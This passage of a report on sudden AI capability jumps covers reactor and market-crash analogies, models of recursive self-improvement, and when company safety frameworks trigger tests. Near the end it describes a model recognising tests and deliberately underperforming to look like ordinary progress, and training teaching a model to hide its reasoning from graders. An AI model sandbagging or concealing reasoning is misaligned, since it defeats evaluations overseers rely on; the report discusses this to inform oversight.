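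The reaction rate doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and these 14 doublings increased it about 16,000-fold. The maximum output that day was about half a watt. Each fission led to an average of 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), so a doubling took about 1,155 rounds of fission, each lasting about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons appear immediately after a fission, but a small share emerge later, and this delay kept the growth slow enough to control. If k had been about 0.65% above 1, the immediate neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction, and it would have grown far too fast for anyone to manage by hand.

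The overseers in Chicago could therefore detect changes quickly, respond quickly and keep the process slow. Any one cadmium strip could bring the pile back below the threshold.

### Does AI resemble a reactor?

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses Fermi's pile to argue against the assumption that similar designs behave similarly. Someone without Fermi's theory might have expected a pile of 57 layers to behave much like one of 56. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky applied the same point to the claim that a slightly weaker system always comes first. An almost critical pile did come before the critical one, but by Yudkowsky's account only an hour before.

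The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) dates experiments to measure k to July 1941, and by July 1942 smaller piles had produced enough data for a design. These forerunners were useless as power stations, so nobody could have predicted them from Christiano's argument about profitable earlier versions. But they were very useful for judging what the next pile would do. A weak version of a new AI method could help overseers in the same way, if somebody knows what to measure.

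Yudkowsky himself calls the analogy inexact. A uranium pile repeats the same reaction, but a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement each time because it can't apply the same one twice to the same line of code. The neutrons in a pile also multiply without adding uranium, so k can stay constant as their number grows. A more capable AI might raise its own k, or lower it by using up the easy discoveries.

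A commenter on the essay argues instead that Fermi had a precise model that predicted a large change at a particular layer, while the critics of gradual AI progress had no comparable model. If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* accepts that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood chain reactions, but treats this as a reason for more caution. It also describes how the Castle Bravo bomb test surprised nuclear physicists by releasing three times the expected energy, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert.

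Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, objects to confusing two nuclear jumps. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the first, in which a single pile goes quickly from almost inactive to highly reactive. The second, a jump in the power of explosives, happened mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Even if bombs had improved smoothly during the seven years after the discovery of fission, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The sudden arrival of the atomic bomb is therefore weak evidence that AI will arrive suddenly, but this does not refute Yudkowsky's point about thresholds.

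### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

The case of the American broker Knight Capital is a much closer example of a small change with an unnoticed effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in its October 2013 order against the firm.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers when a technician failed to copy it to one of them, and nobody checked the installation. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, an order-handling function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and never retested Power Peg.

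The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the server software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server turned customers' requests into an endless stream of orders. Staff soon saw that something was wrong and looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

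Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 small customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm ultimately lost over $460 million. The SEC criticised Knight for having no check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a check could have revealed a fault without identifying Power Peg, because the system was sending out millions of orders in response to only 212. Knight also lacked adequate written guidance for staff on responding to a serious technical failure.

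### The Flash Crash: a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, an automatic rule stopped a similar runaway process in US financial markets before people understood it. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the day's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of the same size by this investor, people and programs also considered price and time, and the sale took more than five hours. The small change in selling instructions removed the main reasons to slow down, and this sale took about 20 minutes.

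High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Traders could see prices falling but could not tell why. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28.

At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because the queued orders could have pushed the price too far. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover.

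The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading when prices moved abnormally so that people could assess the risk, which left few serious offers in the market. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before, and some shares sold for a cent. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., as people checked their data and resumed trading. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The official explanation took almost five months. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash through fake orders.

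### How well the comparisons fit AI

For AI, the ten historical jumps are most useful as evidence of how rarely a century of progress on something people measure happens at once. They are less useful as evidence about speed, because each new cable, bridge or missile took time to build even after its designers knew what to do, whereas a company can copy improved software to thousands of machines within hours.

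Chicago Pile-1 resembles an AI near a threshold of self-improvement, because steadily adding material eventually changed how the pile behaved. But Fermi could measure how close he was to the threshold, and nobody can reliably do that for an AI. A low reading from a pile also means a weak reaction, because a pile behaves the same way whether or not it is being measured, while an AI that can recognise a test might deliberately do badly on it.

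Knight's accident, like the scenario, involved a minor software change, warnings that nobody read, and a hurried repair that increased the damage. But the server gained no new ability and could not resist its operators, and its losses appeared in the firm's accounts the same morning. If it had instead become better at choosing shares, the staff might never have received the 97 warning emails and would have had little reason to look for a fault.

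The Flash Crash suggests that overseers can respond faster by agreeing on an automatic stop in advance. The exchange could halt trading without knowing who was selling or why, but it needed a price that updated many times a second, a limit to compare it with, and control over the market. A developer could pause an AI system when it uses too much computing power or makes unusual connections, but the system's research skill might jump without changing either. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, whereas a developer cannot recall a copy of a model already running on someone else's machines.

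## How fast could AI improve after a jump?

In the standard model of AI progress, growth could become too fast for the model to describe about seven months after a sudden tenfold gain in software quality. Under slightly different assumptions, progress would slow down instead. The outcome depends largely on one ratio, which researchers have estimated only roughly. The seven-month figure also assumes that AI does all the work of AI research and that every improvement speeds up the research at once, and neither is true today.

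### The standard model

Economists have long modelled how research produces new ideas, and Chan and colleagues apply one of their equations to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of the software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

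As long as people do all the research and their number stays the same, the percentage growth of A keeps falling. Automation changes this because more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. They therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant, although they call this a potentially questionable assumption when the gain is in ability and not in efficiency. The growth rate is then

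(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is another constant. What happens next depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β:

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

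Nobody expects infinite progress. Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. But the date of the breakdown is a convenient measure of how soon growth would become extreme. If g is the present growth rate, the model breaks down after a time of

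1 ÷ ((λ − β) × g).

### What one jump does

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the central values that Chan and colleagues use. This makes r about 1.39 and λ − β 0.39. They assume that A currently doubles every 4.5 months, a growth rate of 0.154 a month. The model then breaks down after 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. Other ways of defining the doubling time give 11.54 or 19.00 months. They present the example as an illustration, not a forecast.

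Suppose a small change makes A ten times as large overnight. The growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.5, and the breakdown is then 6.8 months away. The result is very different if r is lower. The table compares three values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and changing only λ.

| | r = 0.61 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double A just before the jump | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
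| Time to double A at the new growth rate | 11.0 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Lead over the path without a jump, six months later | 6.5-fold | 10-fold | about 800-fold |
| Time the model would have needed to make the same gain without the jump | 24 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Time until the model breaks down | Never | Never | 6.8 months |

At an r of 0.61, the developer keeps its better software, but its advantage over the path without a jump shrinks to about fivefold after one year and twofold after five years. At an r of 1.39, the advantage grows faster and faster, even though the jump only moves the software ten months further along the curve it was already on. The breakdown therefore comes ten months sooner. If overseers could not have coped with the last seven months of that curve, the jump takes away the time they had to prepare for those months.

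Progress might also consist mostly of jumps. Li and colleagues model this by letting improvements arrive at random, more often as A rises, while keeping the present average growth rate the same. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the breakdown almost always comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months from now. If each one multiplies A by ten, the breakdown comes after 25 months on average, but the 90% range runs from 6.9 to 57 months, and the chance that it happens within a year rises from practically zero to about 20%. Large, rare jumps make the date much harder to predict, even for someone who knows r exactly.

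### Changes that alter the loop itself

A small change could raise A once, or it could also start a self-amplifying loop of AI improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates these possibilities with a reproduction number that has a threshold at 1, like k in Fermi's reactor. The number compares how much each improvement in AI helps the next round of research with how much harder that round has become. In the paper's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly without a self-amplifying loop, or have such a loop before anything looks unusual.

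*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a similar test for research that AI has only partly automated. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

r × p × q > 1.

Here p is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and q is the percentage by which capability rises when the algorithms become 1% more efficient. Under full automation in the standard model, p × q equals 1, which leaves the condition that r must exceed 1. Suppose r is 1.39 but p × q is only 0.6, because AI still helps with just part of the work. The product is 0.83 and the loop fades. If a new skill raises p × q to 0.8, the product becomes 1.11 and the loop sustains itself. (The values of p × q are invented.)

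The last tasks to be automated could matter a great deal. If people must still do a tenth of the work on each project, such as choosing which experiments to run, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. A change that gives AI the missing skill removes that limit. The altered grading rule at the invented company is such a change, because the model learned from it to carry out projects that last for weeks. The change might add little to A, measured as an average of test scores, but affect later growth much more than a tenfold gain in efficiency would.

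The gains from such a loop could still run out quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving only one part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts one step to a tenth of that, the total falls from 100 to 55. Cutting it to a hundredth brings the total to 50.5. Without progress on the other step, efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can only become twice as fast.

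According to the paper, AI will probably help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures. Progress in algorithms and other easily checked work could also speed up without a similar speedup in the abilities that most of the economy needs. That would be enough to keep the research loop going, although people outside the field might notice little at first.

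A new architecture could restart a feedback loop that had run out. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a design approaches the limit of what it can do. If each improvement helps later research by a fixed amount, the reproduction number might start at 1.5, fall to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and keep falling. A breakthrough at that point that doubled the distance from the starting point to the limit would raise the number from 1 to 2.5. These figures use Burtsev's reference curve with an invented feedback strength. Such a breakthrough would be more like the missing insight that Bostrom and Byrnes imagine than like a one-off gain in efficiency.

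The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose each of two companies gains 0.7 units of further progress from every unit it makes and 0.4 from every unit its rival makes. Each company's own loop is below the threshold of 1, but if both gain one unit, each gains 1.1 in the next round, so the industry as a whole is above it. Staff who measured only their own company's loop would conclude that it was fading.

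### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would be improving ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

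The calculation is simple. Each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last, starting from 4.5 months. The growth rate is ten times as high after 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months.

This seems inconsistent with the breakdown at 16.65 months because the sum is calculated with a pace that stays constant within each doubling and then steps up. If the pace rises continuously, progress is ten times as fast after 15 months, and the breakdown follows less than two months later.

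The estimates are much less certain than these dates suggest. The 90% credible intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third is entirely above 1. Li and colleagues fit a probability curve to the first interval and find a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the breakdown is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. If r is only just above 1, an explosion is still certain in the model but could be decades away.

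The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, even though they sometimes duplicate one another's work. Ord says λ is usually assumed to be at most 1. In that case, r could exceed 1 only if β were also lower.

There is another way to estimate r. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The paper lists estimates that training algorithms become 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 10 times as efficient each year, depending on the method and on how much of the training process they cover. It also cites growth of two to three times a year in staff and about 3.3 times a year in chips. Suppose total research effort triples each year. Dividing the logarithms gives:

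| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 |

These published estimates of efficiency lie on both sides of the threshold. This version of r also includes the contribution of new chips to research. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows, which is the relevant case if software improves much faster than anyone can build hardware.

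They give several other reasons why the historical estimates could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger training runs. Some algorithms, including the transformer, also help much more at large scale. Both would make the estimates of r too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in later training and in harnesses, and count researchers without accounting for their ability. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, so a more capable AI could contribute more than one would expect from the number of copies. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, which could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Economists have also tested the model mainly on growth of a few percent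 a year, not on the much faster growth it predicts here.

### What could hold the loop back?

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. The equation allows for diminishing returns through λ and β, but not for the other three.

Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a hundred times as many AI researchers would propose far more ideas than the same chips could test. If an idea has to succeed in a trial 1% as large as the company's biggest training run before anyone can trust it, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many trials a month. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem, because they improve the trials and the biggest run by the same proportion. According to Chan and colleagues'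 summary of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if trials have to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

Nobody knows whether the need for large experiments would limit how fast AI could improve after a jump. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. It might also run experiments with less computing power, choose them more carefully, or use methods that need fewer of them. But small trials can miss gains that appear only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their attempt as inconclusive.

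Final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, according to an estimate that the paper cites. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. This makes a shortage of computing power plausible, but it could also mean that better planning would save a great deal of it.

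A shortage of chips would not prevent the first jump, since a small change by definition needs few of them, but it would mostly slow later progress. A company might gain the equivalent of a million researchers overnight, but they would all have to share its existing chips. Some could improve harnesses or write more efficient code, which needs less experimental training, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that gains in these areas will come easily and may run out.

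A shortage of data could also limit how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Training on problems with checkable answers has eased the shortage in mathematics and coding, and it suits AI research too, because an AI can try a change and measure the result. Biology may depend more on slow and expensive laboratory work, so AI abilities there might not keep up.

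The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is mostly theoretical, and there is little data on which tasks will resist automation. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others, who find that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle overcome the bottlenecks these tasks create. Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips. This longer economic feedback loop could relieve a shortage of computing power, but only as fast as companies can build and install the hardware.

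### Generation time

A new training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. The standard model leaves out this delay by treating feedback as continuous, so that any improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord instead bases his analysis on the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites its own harness, months for a new training run, and decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

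If each generation takes a fixed time, A cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of A's current value. A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each generation takes three months, A rises more than three-million-fold in 15 months but is still finite. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in three months.

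For A to become infinite, the generations must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Halving the generation time each round is enough: if the first takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, all of them together take four years. Dividing the first generation time by 2, 3, 4 and so on is not enough, because the total still grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He concludes that growth faster than exponential, but without a date at which it becomes infinite, is the more natural expectation. (His paper writes r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but is a different quantity.)

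Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the standard model. In their version, the difficulty of research depends on today's software, but the number of AI researchers depends on software from some months earlier. Any fixed delay then prevents infinite growth in finite time, whatever the value of r, but growth still speeds up. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the total number of times software has doubled grows twofold about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that had doubled ten times would double another ten times in the next 6.4 months, and twenty more times in the 6.4 months after that.

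The delay slows early growth, so the explosion takes about twice as long to look dramatic. Solving their equation with these values, and with A constant before the start, gives only about a tenfold rise in A after a year and a half, when the version without a delay breaks down. After three years, A has risen roughly 5,000-fold, compared with 256-fold if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

In the same model, a tenfold jump at the start is followed by almost no further progress for three months, because the older AI is still doing the research and the next ideas are now harder to find. Once the new system takes over the research, A more than doubles in three months. The delay could give overseers valuable time if the jump comes from a new architecture, but it could be too short to matter if the jump comes from a new harness.

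In Burtsev's model, faster research also cannot make up for long development cycles. If the reproduction number is 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most half in each cycle, however much research a company does. The gain could therefore grow at most about fivefold a year with three-month cycles, and about 130-fold with one-month cycles. A small change that shortens the cycle could speed up an existing loop more than a change that makes each new model somewhat better.

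Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up at first, while AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. Once that time cannot get much shorter, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential. Later it would slow as the software approached a ceiling, which might be a limit of the training data or the type of AI rather than of intelligence itself. He adds that progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI merely made research ten times as fast permanently, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

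### What do measurements show in 2026?

Measurements so far suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, for self-sustaining acceleration, each one-point rise on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been around 9% a point, based on a rough calculation from reported improvements in engineers' productivity. At 15 points a year, research productivity would have to rise about eightfold each year to reach the threshold, but at 9% a point it rises about 3.6-fold.

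The paper also finds ample evidence that this gain has been increasing lately, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. Two of the researchers wrote a note on the work, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several ways an acceleration might fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a rapid, long-lasting one. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

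Companies' own figures show how quickly AI has taken on more research work. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of AI activity for every human working day. They point out that neither r nor the effective amount of research labour can be determined from such figures. An AI can work for three days on a task that a good researcher would have finished in an hour or chosen not to start. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, and its staff still steered the work.

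Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's development, but it says of an AI that can design and build its own successor, "We are not there yet". Epoch's index, the broadest public measure, shows no recent doubling of the pace. Doubling the rate since 2024 would mean about 30 points a year, and the recent rate is about half that. However, the index would not immediately show faster research inside a company.

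Better estimates would need information that companies mostly keep private. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research, or on how fast that amount is growing. It also calls for companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would add the generation times of their main training processes to that list, since a loop that takes three months and one that takes three days can have the same r.

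## How soon could tests reveal a jump?

The first safety frameworks scheduled tests mainly by growth in computing power, which a small design change may hardly affect. Current frameworks rely more on stages of development and on a company's own judgement that a model has changed. This suits small design changes better, but only if staff realise that something important has changed. Tests can also miss a jump because their scores have a ceiling or because the model performs below its ability.

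### When do companies test?

A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and dealing with dangerous abilities in its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since published their own.

The early frameworks used effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to decide when to test. If a company trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and also after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training on existing models. According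 to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's rule in late 2024 was to check whether effective compute had grown more than fourfold or six months had passed since the last full assessment.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in 3.8 months, quadruples in 7.6 and grows sixfold in 9.8, so Anthropic's six-month limit would usually have come first. The post criticized Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether either limit had been reached, and called for a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months. A reply said the policy already contained that commitment.

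A small design change can improve a model sharply without adding enough computing power to trigger a new test. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added less than 4% to the GPU-hours used to train its base model, so a trigger based only on raw computing power would not have required a test, despite the leap in the model's maths score. Effective compute should include such a gain, but the company can't add the gain to the total until somebody has measured it, and that measurement is the kind of result the test was supposed to provide.

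Testing at fixed intervals avoids this problem. If tests run every six months and a jump happens at a random moment, the next test comes three months later on average and six at most. That is slow if growth continues quickly. In the growth model with an r of 1.39, the model breaks down 6.8 months after a tenfold jump, so the longest wait would use up almost all of that time.

### The frameworks in force

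Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now ties tests to releases and versions of a model. Staff assess a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, they look for important changes at the end of a post-training run, the training that follows learning to predict text. They consider the model's size, origin and results on general tests. They then do a full assessment if the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement that its risks were acceptable. The invented company's altered grading rule would trigger this check, but staff might see only a rise from 94% to 96%.

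Google also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which should give warning before a model reaches that level between two assessments. How far below they should be depends on the usual pace of progress. Suppose models gain 5 points between assessments and the alert is 10 points below the dangerous level. A jump of 12 points could carry a model from just under the alert to above the dangerous level before anyone tests it again. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up, but this helps only after staff have noticed the change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a similar margin, allowing the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

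The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks than those already analysed, either because the model might act against its developers' intentions or because it can automate research. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be long after the model gained the ability, and they never begin if staff underrate the model. The regular report partly guards against this because it must cover any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if staff see nothing unusual in it.

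Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The second condition is hard to apply to a sudden jump. Suppose an index of capability rises by 15 points a year, and a small change adds five points overnight. If the old trend then resumes, the index gains 8.75 points in three months instead of 3.75, more than double. Over a full year it gains 20 instead of 15, only a third more. Whether the pace seems to have doubled therefore depends on how long a period the company measures. And if an engineer found the change without much help from AI, the jump might not count until AI systems had begun to build on it.

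OpenAI has moved its tests to earlier stages. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a High level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Tests can therefore find an important ability before release, at least in a field where testers are already looking for it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before the company offers it more widely.

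OpenAI also has rules for its published reports, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (EU). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. That requirement could cover a new harness, which many other triggers don't.

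The table compares how several triggers would respond to three kinds of small change.

| Trigger | New harness for a model already in use | New grading rule in post-training | New architecture on the same training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power has doubled | No | Probably not | No |
| Effective compute has doubled | Only once staff measure the gain | Only once staff measure the gain | Only once staff measure the gain |
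| Six months have passed | After three months on average | After three months on average | After three months on average |
| A post-training run has ended (Google) | No | Yes | Yes, if staff treat it as a later version |
| A model is about to enter internal use (OpenAI) | No, because it is already there | Yes | Yes |
| A new model is about to leave the company (Google) | No | Yes, but perhaps after months of internal use | Yes, but perhaps after months of internal use |

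No trigger in the table catches every small change immediately. A new harness is the hardest change to catch and the one that can take effect the same day.

### Legal thresholds

Laws use computing power mainly to decide which models and companies they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. A company that already trains models above these thresholds has legal duties whether or not it makes a small design change. Because the change doesn't cross a new threshold, the thresholds alone don't prompt anyone to test again.

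A new method that needs little computing power could fall outside these laws. Byrnes expects his brain-like method to need about 2 × 10²² operations, a five-hundredth of the European threshold and a five-thousandth of the Californian one. European officials can classify a model below the threshold as risky, but only if they know about it. If the jump instead comes from a large company's existing models, regulators will at least know from the thresholds which company to watch.

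Reporting rules also have gaps for the companies they cover. Chan and colleagues write that existing mandatory rules either don't adequately cover internal use of AI for AI research or don't specify which measurements to report. A regulator could therefore receive every document the law requires and still not know that a new model had doubled the speed of AI research.

### What a well-timed test can miss

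A test stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it. On the invented test pitched at 150, gaining ten points of ability changes the score a lot in the middle of the curve, but going from 165 to 175 raises it only from 98.9% to 99.9%, or about one more correct answer in a hundred.

METR has a similar problem measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a small change raised a model's horizon from 20 hours to 200, METR might report both results as "at least 16 hours".

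Longer tasks would help, but they're expensive and soon become too short. If METR wrote 20 tasks that each take a person a month and paid three people to attempt each one for comparison, the attempts alone would take five years of human work. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time of the horizon at about three months, so a test with tasks four times as long would stay useful for about six months longer. Models still fall short of the top score on some research tests, though. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

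Weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do, even on a hard test. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably conclude that it can't do the task. If a harness allows 50 independent attempts and recognises a correct one, the model succeeds 92% of the time. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter in practice.

Google tries to allow for this by testing models with suitable tools and extra computing power, because outsiders may work harder than its testers to draw out an ability. For AI research, Google thinks no outsider is likely to try harder than it does, so it may also use its own research progress as evidence. Real work can reveal abilities that a short test misses. But by the time research has visibly sped up, the feedback loop may already be running, and staff may credit the speedup to something else,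 as staff at the invented company did with the new chips.

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. Suppose its predecessor solved 60% of a set of tasks and the new model can solve 90%. If it deliberately failed 31% of the tasks it could solve, it would score 62%, which would look like ordinary progress. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of future highly trusted systems, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

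Companies have begun to look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. Google tracks stealth and awareness of circumstances as a separate risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice that developers measure whether a model recognises tests and set limits that block further work. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's chain of thought, since training might otherwise teach the model to hide its reasoning. These measures should help when the model writes down that it has recognised a test, but its chain of thought will not reveal recognition that it leaves unwritten.

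Outside evaluators face a further delay because companies use new systems internally first. Google's safeguards for models that can automate research apply to outside release and high-risk internal use, but the company can develop such models further without those safeguards. Suppose a company makes a tenfold jump and uses the resulting model internally for three months before outsiders test it. In the growth model with an r of 1.39, the software would improve more than fourfold in those months, so the outsiders would be testing a model that the company had already surpassed.

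### How long does it take to recognise acceleration?

Overseers also need to know whether a jump has started an acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate how quickly an ideal observer could tell. This observer sees every improvement in AI as it happens, knows its exact size, and knows how often improvements used to arrive. The observer only has to decide whether improvements are still arriving at the same average rate or each one is making the next arrive sooner.

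The calculation uses the growth model with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. In this model, a 1% improvement raises the rate of later improvements by 0.4%, a doubling raises it by 31%, and a tenfold gain raises it by 145%. The waits between improvements vary at random even when the rate is constant, so one short wait is weak evidence that the rate has risen. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements and then decides once whether the rate has risen, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

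The best way to decide is to give each wait a score and add up the scores. For a wait that follows k earlier improvements, the score is

kℓ − (e^(kℓ) − 1) × (length of the wait ÷ average wait at the start),

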